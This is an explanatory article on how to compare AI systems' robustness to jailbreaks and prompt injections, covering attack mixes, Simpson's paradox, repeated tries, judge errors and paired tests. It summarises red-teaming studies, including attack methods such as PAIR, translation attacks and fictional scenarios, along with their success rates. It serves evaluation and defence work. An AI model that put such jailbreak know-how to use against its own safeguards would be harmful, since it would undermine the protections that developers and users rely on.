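# Comparing the robustness of AI systems that face different attacks

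## Why a lower attack success rate need not mean a safer system

An attack on an AI system uses the text or images the system takes in to try to make it do something its developer or user does not want. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model past its developer's rules, for instance to obtain an answer the model would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection (often called "indirect prompt injection") places instructions in material the system handles for someone, such as an email, a web page or a code repository, so that the system follows the attacker instead of the user. Both exploit the lack of a strict internal separation in a language model between its developer's commands and everything else it reads, a weakness that *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) compares to a well-known flaw in databases.

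The *target system* is the AI system under attack, including the model and its settings, filters and tools, so one model behind two different filters counts as two target systems. Its *adversarial workload* is all the attacks it receives in a test or a period of use, including their kinds, difficulty and number. A *judge*, who may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share that the judge counts as successes. Some studies calculate it over individual attacks, and others over attack goals, counting a goal as achieved if at least one of many tries succeeds. The example below uses individual attacks. The ASR excludes harmless requests, which arrive alongside attacks in real use. The *traffic mix* is the share of harmless requests and of each kind of attack among all the requests a system receives.

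Buyers compare attack success rates to choose between two assistants, and developers compare them to check whether a new version improves on the last one. Public evaluators are interested in them too. A model developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring prompt injection contest that Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government counterpart and several large developers.

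People compare attack success rates to learn about *robustness*, a system's resistance to attack under a stated *threat model* (a statement of what attackers want, what they can do and what counts as their success). Inferring robustness from a rate takes an argument. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the descriptive statement that the judge counted fewer successes in one case than in another from the evaluative claim that one thing is better than the other. Even perfectly accurate counts can establish the descriptive statement without establishing the evaluative claim.

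### Two systems and 20,000 attacks

Suppose that two systems each receive 10,000 attacks, some crude and some skilled, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The numbers are invented.

| | Crude attacks | Skilled attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 180 of 9,000 succeed (2%) | 400 of 1,000 succeed (40%) | 580 of 10,000 succeed (5.8%) |
| System B | 20 of 2,000 succeed (1%) | 2,400 of 8,000 succeed (30%) | 2,420 of 10,000 succeed (24.2%) |

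System B does better than System A against both crude and skilled attacks, the only two kinds in the example. Attacks on B still succeed about four times as often overall, because four in five of the attempts on B were skilled, compared with one in ten of those on A. Anyone who sees only the last column will therefore buy A.

Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*: an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within groups of that population. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around the turn of the century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares Chinese figures from February 2020 with Italian figures from early March. In every age group, a smaller share of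 confirmed cases had died in Italy than in China, but the share for all ages together was higher in Italy. This happened because most of the Italian cases were people aged 60 or older, who were far more likely to die in either country, while most of the Chinese cases were people between 30 and 59.

The arithmetic is short. Let $k$ stand for a kind of attack, $w_{s,k}$ for the share of system $s$'s attacks that are of kind $k$, and $p_{s,k}$ for the success rate of that kind against that system. The observed rate is then

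$$R_s = \sum_k w_{s,k}\, p_{s,k}.$$

The overall attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058 for System A and 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.242 for System B. Each rate is a weighted average, and the weights differ between the two systems.

Under the formula, each system's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates against crude and skilled attacks, so A's must lie between 2% and 40%, and B's between 1% and 30%. Because these ranges overlap, some pair of workloads can put the systems in the wrong order. If B had let through fewer than 2% of the skilled attacks, no mix of crude and skilled attacks could have made it look worse than A. By a theorem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, B would also have had the lower overall rate if both systems had received the two kinds of attack in the same proportions, whatever those were.

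Reversals would be rare if tables of counts came about at random. The same entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at 3% or less, but adds that this figure depends on assumptions about sampling. Those assumptions look poor for attacks, because skilled attackers do not spread their attempts evenly over the available targets. A difference in workload can also make the gap between two systems look half or twice its real size without changing their order, and then nothing in the result looks odd enough to make anyone check.

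### What belongs to the workload and what to the system

The shares $w$ describe the mix of attackers a system happens to face, which System A's design does not fix. Suppose that 3,000 of System A's 10,000 attacks next month are skilled, up from 1,000, while the system stays the same. Its attack success rate becomes 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134, or 13.4%, and a manager who watches only this rate will wrongly conclude that the system has become less secure. Such a difference between the attacks in two settings is called a *distribution shift*. It can occur between one month and the next, between a laboratory test and real use, or, as with A and B, between two systems over the same period.

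Of the figures in the table, the conditional rates $p$ (2% and 40% for A, 1% and 30% for B) come closest to measuring a property of the system. They may still partly reflect the attackers, because "skilled" is a broad label. If the skilled attacks on A were on the whole cleverer than those on B, that difference would explain part of the gap between 40% and 30%. The section "How much a hidden difference between attackers could change the result" covers this possibility.

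Skill is a *covariate* here, a feature of an attack or attacker that may affect success. Intent and type of attack are others. A covariate causes *confounding*, the distortion of a comparison, when it differs between the two systems' attackers and also affects success. Skill meets both conditions in the example. Skilled attacks make up 10% of the attacks on A and 80% of those on B, and they are 20 times as likely as crude ones to succeed against A and 30 times as likely against B. If either condition fails, the covariate does not confound the comparison. If the attackers of A and B differed only in the hour at which they worked, and the hour did not affect success, one could compare 5.8% with 24.2% directly.

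Success rates differ widely between real kinds of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. When they tried to extract confidential information, 7.8% of direct attempts and 29.8% of indirect attempts succeeded. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8% and 15.9%. Two identical systems could therefore show a roughly fourfold gap, about as large as the one between A and B, because one faced direct attempts and the other indirect ones. These figures are averages over many models and over people who chose what to try, so they reflect both the difficulty of each kind of attack and the skill of the people who used it, but the gap is still large enough that a comparison should control for the kind of attack.

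### Who decides which attacks reach which system

How much confounding to expect depends on how attacks were matched to systems. An evaluator can assign the attacks, competitors can choose their own targets, or, in real use, nobody assigns them.

Where an evaluator chooses the attacks, the shares are under control, at least in principle. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies with experiments of its own, took 100 harmful requests and ran a matched set of attacks and defences on 11 models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with the same 50 requests for each model. Their results make it easy to see what the matching buys. With a Qwen3 model as the judge, the model Vicuna gave way on a larger share of goals than Llama 2 under every one of the eight methods, and if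 all methods count equally its average is 47% against 10%. Now imagine a careless evaluator who draws on only two of those methods. Translation attacks succeeded on 2% of goals for Llama 2 and 6% for Vicuna, and fictional-scenario attacks on 30% and 32%. If nine-tenths of Llama 2's attacks were fictional scenarios and nine-tenths of Vicuna's were translations, and the other method made up the remaining tenth in each case, Llama 2 would score 27% and Vicuna 9%. The conditional rates are the measured ones. The lopsided mix is made up, and it is enough to turn the order round. (With 50 goals per cell, the gap between 30% and 32% is a single goal, so nobody should lean on the measured differences themselves.)

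Rankings of models can hold up when the choice of attacks changes. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) ranks language models by their resistance to attacks that its evaluators selected, then repeats the ranking under other selection rules, including one that produced a set three times as large and one that left out the highest-scoring attacks. The overall ranking hardly changed. This is reassuring for tests of this design, where any change in the selection applies to every model, but it has no bearing on comparisons in which one model faces weak attacks and another faces strong ones.

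Competitions draw on human ingenuity but give up control over how much each model is attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of the Gray Swan contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each entrant, so that reputation would not affect which models people attacked. Entrants could still move between models and scenarios as they liked, and effort was uneven. Three of the models could not process images and so received no attacks in the computer-use scenarios, where an agent works from screenshots. This affects the gaps between models, because Gemini's rate was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% where agents called software tools. Dziemian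 and colleagues note that without computer use Gemini would still rank last, but by a much smaller margin.

Dziemian and colleagues nonetheless attribute the ranking to the models, not the attackers. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, the number of attackers showed no clear relation to the success rate, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. These are decent reasons, but the number of attackers is a weak measure of their skill, especially since Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that a few skilled entrants had an outsized influence on the results. The ranking would also have been stable if those few kept returning to the same models.

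The range argument from the two-system example is more useful here. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.6% for tool use and 1.1% for computer use, so no mix of those two settings could bring its overall rate near Gemini's 8.9%. Only a very large difference in attackers' skill within each setting could explain that gap, and such a difference seems unlikely. A modest difference in attackers' effort would be enough to explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployment.

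When a contest recurs, the attack scenarios can also change over time. Gray Swan's contest has run repeatedly since late 2025, and the organisers planned to write new scenarios for each round. A developer who compares a new version's attack success rate with an old version's rate from an earlier round is therefore comparing two sets of scenarios as well as two versions.

In real use, attackers choose targets they expect to gain something from, and they give up when they stop expecting it. Pfister and colleagues include this in their formal model of attacks by making the distribution of attackers' sessions depend on both the application and its defence. This makes it harder to separate the workload from the system. Suppose System B's filter stops crude attacks so well that casual attackers leave and mostly skilled ones stay. Then the filter is partly responsible for the 80% share of skilled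 attacks that System B faces.

The same complication arises in the Covid-19 study. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the age of patients as a *mediator*, a step on one of the paths by which the country affects the death rate, and they separate that path from the direct one, which runs through factors such as hospitals and policy. For an AI system, the direct path corresponds to how well it resists an attack of a given kind, and the path through the mix of attacks corresponds to which attacks it attracts. A buyer may reasonably care about both, but the overall rate combines them. "Adjusting for a different mix of attacks" shows how to hold the mix fixed. That method needs a record of each attack's kind, which in real use somebody has to work out afterwards, usually from the text of the attack alone.

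## What an attack success rate measures

Two attack success rates can differ even when the same attacks reach the same system, because the people who calculated them counted different things. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this problem with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. If the first figure covers two years and the second covers three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better. Both figures may be exact, but even a much larger trial would not make them comparable, because they estimate different quantities.

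Statisticians call the quantity that someone wants to learn from a measured rate an *estimand*. People who compare two systems' attack success rates are using those rates as evidence to compare two estimands.

### Threat models and estimands

In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model has three parts. The success criteria settle which responses count as successes. A distribution of goals lists what attackers want from the system and how common each goal is. The conditions cover whatever else limits an attacker: what they know about the system, whether they can practise on it or only on a different one, how many tries they get. Once an evaluator has fixed all three, there is a definite number to estimate. With one try per goal it is

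$$a = \Pr_{g \sim D}\,[\,s(r_g, g) = 1\,],$$

where $g$ is a goal drawn at random from the distribution $D$, $r_g$ is the system's response, and $s$ equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 if it does not.

An evaluator can't observe $a$ directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of goals in place of $D$ and a judge in place of $s$, and either can be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that comparing the two estimands would support the intended claim. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that each rate measures its own estimand properly. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, an evaluator could define success as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the resulting rate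 would have nothing to do with safety.

Using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee either condition. If a developer has trained the new version of a system on the test's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in that version as it did in the old one. A fair comparison also does not always need identical procedures. For example, a system for use in Canada needs tests in English and in French, with the same definition of success for both.

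An attack success rate can mislead when the requests used to test the models don't clearly violate a policy. For an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 complied with 31% of them and Vicuna with 52%, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be fine in two. A high success rate on such a list mostly reflects models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

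The source of the goals also limits what a rate from real use can show. Suppose a developer collects the harmful requests that users send and finds that the system complies more often in one area of risk than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this comparison as a statement about what happens in use. It does not establish that the system is more vulnerable in the first area, since users may be asking for easier things there. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two systems. System A's 5.8% in the earlier example correctly measures how often its own attackers succeeded. Someone planning for next month's incidents needs that number if they expect the same attackers, but a buyer who expects different attackers needs a different number.

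### Four candidates for a system's own robustness

Buyers and developers usually want a figure that still describes the system when the attackers change. At least four quantities could serve this purpose, and each measures something different.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average success over a fixed distribution of attacks | How often would this mix of attacks get through? |
| Success at each level of attack difficulty | How good must an attack be before it starts to get through? |
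| Worst-case success | How often does the best attack get through? |
| Effort needed for a first success | What does it cost an attacker to get through once? |

In the earlier example, System B does better than System A under all four meanings, so there is no need to choose between them. B has the lower success rate against both kinds of attack, so it also has the lower average under any shared mix and the lower worst case. If every try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average. For skilled attacks, that is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 tries on B and 1/0.4 = 2.5 on A.

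Measurements of real models do not always agree so neatly. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attack methods against six hosted models. Averaged over the methods, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 4.7% of requests and Gemini 3 Flash to 9.2%. Under the most successful method for each model, the order reversed, with GPT-5.2 at 41.8% and Gemini 3 Flash at 36.0%. With about 100 requests per method, this second gap amounts to some six requests, so a repeat might not reproduce the reversal. But GPT-5.2's two-to-one advantage on the average clearly does not carry over to its worst case, because one method works well on it even though most hardly work.

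Averaging across attacks can also make less capable models look safer than they are. Ministral-8B gave harmful responses to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to an average of 24.8% after the attacks had rewritten them. Hong and colleagues found cases in which a model answered the plain request but could not understand the rewritten one. Ministral-8B's average under attack makes it look safer than Yi-1.5-6B, which averaged 46.4%, although the two complied with plain requests about equally often. A sensible attacker would use the plain request, so a worst-case measure should include requests with no attack applied.

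The worst case can't be measured directly, because nobody can try every attack. The highest success rate in a test is a lower bound on it, and how tight the bound is depends on how hard the tester tried. For example, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that 17 of 42 models that process images lost at least 20 percentage points of measured robustness when a light attack was replaced with a version of the same attack that had a much larger budget.

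Measuring effort is useful because it separates systems whose success rates look similar. Per-try success rates of 1% and 0.1% are hard to tell apart on a chart, but they correspond to an average of 100 and 1,000 tries per success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness as the cost of finding a working jailbreak. The absolute cost depends partly on how precisely the evaluator chooses to confirm that a jailbreak works. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of confirming samples for every model, so the ratios between models' costs are more informative than the absolute costs. Measuring success at each level of difficulty requires a difficulty scale that is valid for both systems (see "Estimating attack difficulty and system robustness together").

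### Does robustness belong to the system alone?

Researchers disagree about whether any such number describes a system by itself or only a system paired with a threat model.

Several results favour the first view. *AI Security Leaderboard* ranks the models in the same order at every setting of its sensitivity analysis, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the middle, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated strong. The ranking in *Breaking Agent Backbones* was similarly stable under different rules for selecting attacks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats susceptibility as a trait that can be predicted. It repeatedly splits 79 models into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, then estimates each test model's attack success rate using 1 to 100 probe questions. This method would be of little use if a model's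 susceptibility changed completely from one kind of question to the next.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, attach every success rate to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, and deny that it is an intrinsic property of an attack or a defence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about curves that plot success against the number of tries. Such a curve reflects the attack generator and the judge as well as the model, and "is not a model-only property". *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defences meant to stop people from training a cheaper model on another model's answers. How effective such a defence appears depends directly on how many queries the evaluator allows the attacker. Without that number, the paper argues, the measured effect is a property of the threat model, not the defence.

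The most direct evidence for this side comes from *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). It compares the average attack success rate against each model on AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, when attacks arrive through the data an agent reads and when they arrive through the schemas that describe its tools. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two routes (44.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one route was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other. Even when models were ranked by the higher of their two rates, a crude worst case, 15 of the 78 pairs were in a different order from the ranking by data attacks alone.

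These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the sensitivity analysis in *AI Security Leaderboard* changes thresholds and sample sizes within one procedure, while the comparison of attack routes changes the threat model. A ranking could stay the same across all the thresholds and sample sizes tested and still change greatly under a different threat model.

In the formula from the two-system example, the success rates $p_{s,k}$ of system $s$ against each kind of attack $k$, under fixed success criteria, describe the system. Like solubility, they are a disposition, which the system has whether or not anybody attacks it. The dispute is about combining these rates into one number. That requires weights, or a rule such as "take the maximum", and those come from the threat model. If one system has the lower rate for every $k$, we can call it more robust without qualification. If each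 system is better against some attacks, which one is more robust depends on which attacks count. The 35 reversed pairs suggest that such mixed results are common, at least for agents, although some of those pairs may be near-ties that chance could reverse. On present evidence, the second view is safer to work with, and it is the reason for defining robustness under a stated threat model.

### What the number of tries does to the rate

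The conditions in a threat model include the number of tries, which changes the estimand more than almost anything else. Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries, and $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$ for 392, even though the system is equally resistant to each try. With 20 tries per goal at $p = 0.05$, an evaluator could honestly report a success rate of 5% of tries or 64% of goals.

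The number 392 comes from a real comparison. In a 2023 study of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported that their own attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and an established method on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how these rates were produced. For the new method, Huang's team generated eight responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. For the established method, they generated one response per goal. The first rate approximates the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the second is the chance that a single response does. As with the two-year and three-year survival rates, the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is more effective.

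Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment to see how much the extra responses contributed. They varied several settings, including the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's responses differ from one run to the next. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily as the temperature increased. They also sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model reached 88%, and most of the rest were below 60%, all with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but simply repeating a request apparently worked at least as well as most of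 the jailbreak methods.

Differences in success probability between goals can explain why the single-response rate stayed steady while the best-of-49 rate rose. Take two invented systems. Attacks on the first always succeed for 20% of goals and never for the others. Attacks on the second succeed with probability 0.05 on each try, whatever the goal. With one try per goal, the success rates are 20% and 5%. With ten tries they are 20% and 40%, the second system's rate having overtaken the first's at the fifth try. Both counts are correct, but the second system is better for an operator who can lock attackers out after three attempts (14% against 20%), and the first is better for one who cannot.

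Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this variation between goals into a usable formula. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of goals on which at least one of $N$ tries succeeds is then approximately

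$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the pace, and a small value means that many goals have a success probability close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, a single try succeeds on 9% of goals on average and 100 tries succeed on about 74%. Anyone who put the average of 9% into the simpler formula for $K$ tries would predict 99.99%. Halving the share of goals that are still safe takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many tries, which is nearly six times as many in this case.

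Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that the fitted parameters are specific to the chosen goals and to the particular combination of attack, system and judge. They also found a real reversal like the one in the invented example, but between attack methods rather than systems. Of two methods aimed at GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single try had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

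Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal on Vicuna. One attack method succeeded on 32% of goals with a single response each, and another on 64% with up to 25 responses. When the researchers limited both to five candidate responses, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The experiment covers 50 goals in a single run, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, but chance can't easily explain the first method's swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead. However, the second method also went from five separate searches to one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the number of tries alone.

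Attack methods also have settings, and a published rate often comes from the settings that worked best. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine configurations of the attack method PAIR and 36 of bijection learning, each on the same 100 requests. The results for two of their target models were as follows.

| Method and target | Best configuration | Average configuration | At least one configuration succeeds |
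|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |

For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, an evaluator could report 15.9%, 81% or 100% from the same set of responses, depending on how they count successes. Within each attack method, all three ways of counting rank the two models in the same order, so an evaluator can use any of them as long as they use the same one for both models. Comparing Mistral's average of 15.9% with Qwen3's best of 52% would make Mistral look more robust to bijection learning, when it is less robust. The ranking does change with the attack method, since Mistral is more robust than Qwen3 under PAIR and less robust under bijection learning by all three counts. This is further evidence for reporting robustness together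 with a threat model.

An attacker who works through several configurations achieves more than one who uses only the best, because different configurations succeed on different requests. Maple and colleagues therefore argue that the best configuration's success rate is worth reporting but is not the only result that matters, even though a competent attacker will use that configuration. However, the last column of the table partly measures the effect of extra tries. Under bijection learning, it allows the attacker 36 tries at each request, while the first column allows one. If the model's responses vary from run to run, repeating the best configuration 36 times would also have closed some of the gap.

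All of these calculations assume that tries are independent, at least for a given goal. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that near-copies of one prompt, independently generated variants, and attacks that adapt to earlier responses produce quite different curves. Fifty copies of a failed prompt may achieve little more than one. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the success rates per try and per goal side by side, along with how varied the tries were and whether the attacker stopped at the first success. A reader can often use those details to convert one system's rate into the terms of the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues note that repairing the comparison afterwards is often infeasible when such details are missing.

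### What a mistaken judge does to the rate

Suppose that the estimands match. The rates may still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the responses and contribute $\text{TPR} \times a$ to the measured rate. Real failures contribute the rest:

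$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, here called C and D, whose true success probability is 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The paper's figures imply the following error rates.

| | True rate $a$ | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
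| System D | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for System C and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for System D. The judge misses more of the real successes against C and raises more false alarms about D. A buyer would therefore see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems, and knowing that the judge is equally accurate on both would not help the buyer detect the error.

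Judges' errors do vary between systems in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Chouldechova and colleagues cite, noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a judge followed fixed rules, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%. When a language model was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so Sonnet looked safer.

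The choice of judge can also change whether a defence appears to help or harm. Hong and colleagues compared models with and without a defence under three judges. One defence, an automatically tuned safety prompt, raised the share of harmful responses by 3.2 points under the first judge but lowered it under the other two, by 0.8 points (too little to distinguish from zero) and 2.0 points. Hong and colleagues also had one judge score the same saved responses twice. It classified 3% to 18% of them as harmful when the description of what to look for was the attacker's original plain request, and 83% to 94% when the description was the full text of the attack.

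In Nguyen and colleagues, the judges differed most on attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Under a judge based only on standard refusal phrases, these attacks succeeded on 96.0% of goals, the highest rate among eight methods. Under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, they succeeded on 2.7%, the lowest rate. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The choice of judge had less effect on the comparison of target systems in this study. Averaged over the eight methods, Llama 2 had the lowest success rate, Qwen3 the next lowest and Vicuna the highest under all three judges, even though the rates differed several-fold between judges.

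### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the equation for the expected rate can be solved for $a$. Writing $R$ for the measured rate,

$$a = \frac{R - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For System C this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for System D (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the correction removes the false gap. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to apply the success criteria carefully to a sample of responses and decide which were real successes. Each system needs its own sample. Pooling the two samples would give a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23 for both systems, and the corrected rates would be 0.38 and 0.62, which are further apart than the uncorrected 0.46 and 0.60.

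How the checkers select responses matters as well. A random sample from each system gives the TPR and FPR directly. Checkers often prefer to concentrate on the responses that the judge counted as successes, since these are rarer and more interesting, and error rates calculated naively from such a sample are wrong. In that case a different route works. Let $q_1$ be the share of judged successes that turn out to be real, and $q_0$ the share of judged failures that were really successes. Then

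$$a = R\,q_1 + (1-R)\,q_0.$$

For System D, 75% of the judged successes are real and 12.5% of the judged failures are missed successes, so the corrected success rate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. The checkers must still look at some judged failures, because otherwise they can't estimate $q_0$.

The correction makes the estimated success rate less precise. If the checkers read 200 responses from System D, half of them real successes, uncertainty about the TPR and FPR alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on either side. Scoring more attacks with the judge doesn't reduce this margin. When the TPR and FPR are close together, the denominator is near zero and the corrected rate is useless, and sometimes negative.

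False positives distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare, as they are for the strongest current models. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a system with a true rate of 0.5% will measure 1.4%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% will measure 1.1%. The fivefold difference between the systems almost disappears, and most of the counted successes are false positives. For systems in this range, it may be simplest to have people check every success the judge reports and a large sample of the failures it reports.

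Repeated tries increase the effect of a judge's errors, because each response is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count success on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries each, even if no response had succeeded, assuming that its errors are independent. They also report that Llama 2 had a success rate of 0% under all three judges when it gave one response to each of 50 plain requests. With 100 responses to each request, the rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. An informal reading of the responses suggested that about 42% of the goals had a real success. The repeated tries therefore produced both false positives and harmful responses that a single try had missed. An evaluator who counts goals should measure the judge's error rates on whole goals, after all the tries and the selection among them, and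 use those rates to correct the result.

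## Testing every system with the same attacks

The simplest way to give two systems the same workload is to write a fixed list of attacks before anyone has seen either system, then send every attack to both. Such a list is called a *static attack set*. The shares $w$ in the formula for the observed rate are then equal for the two systems, so a gap between their rates can't come from a different mix of attacks.

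An evaluator first chooses goals and defines what counts as achieving them. They then use known attack methods to turn each goal into one or more attack prompts, and finalize the list. Next, they send every prompt to every system with the same number of tries, and record the model version, temperature, developer's instructions, filters and date. A judge applies the same success criteria to all the responses, preferably without knowing which system produced them. Finally, the evaluator compares the systems' results on each prompt.

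In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a fixed set of attack prompts. They took 200 goals from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and ran existing attack methods on four small open models to produce candidate prompts. They kept some of these and sent the same ones to ten other models. Running the attack methods separately against each model would have produced different prompts for each, often with unequal amounts of computing.

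Prompts chosen because they defeat the most models can be worse than random prompts at telling models apart, since an attack that works on every system or on none cannot rank them. When Zhang and colleagues chose prompts purely by how many of the four small models they defeated, the average success rate on the ten test models was 81.8%, and 71.1% of the pairs of models had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Prompts drawn at random from the same pool succeeded only 53.1% of the time but separated 86.7% of the pairs.

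### Comparing the systems prompt by prompt

Suppose that an evaluator sends the same 500 attacks to Systems E and F. The numbers are invented.

| | F resists | F gives way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E resists | 390 | 10 | 400 |
| E gives way | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The attack success rates are 20% for E and 16% for F. If the evaluator treats these rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so the systems might be equally robust. If the evaluator pairs the results by attack, the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. To get the same precision from separate sets of attacks, the evaluator would need nearly 1,900 attacks per system.

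Pairing helps because some attacks are hard for any system to resist. Let $E$ and $F$ equal 1 when an attack succeeds on the system in question and 0 when it fails. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(E-F) = \operatorname{Var}(E) + \operatorname{Var}(F) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(E,F).$$

If the two systems' outcomes were unrelated, about 16 of the 500 attacks would succeed on both. In the table, 70 do, so the covariance is positive and the variance is smaller. Comparing two separate rates leaves out the covariance term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule because it makes a test more sensitive without adding questions.

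The significance test for this comparison is *McNemar's exact test*, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains clearly. The test discards the 460 attacks on which E and F agree, because they carry no information about which system is better. If the systems were equally robust, each of the other 40 attacks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 30 to 10 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 450 tests.

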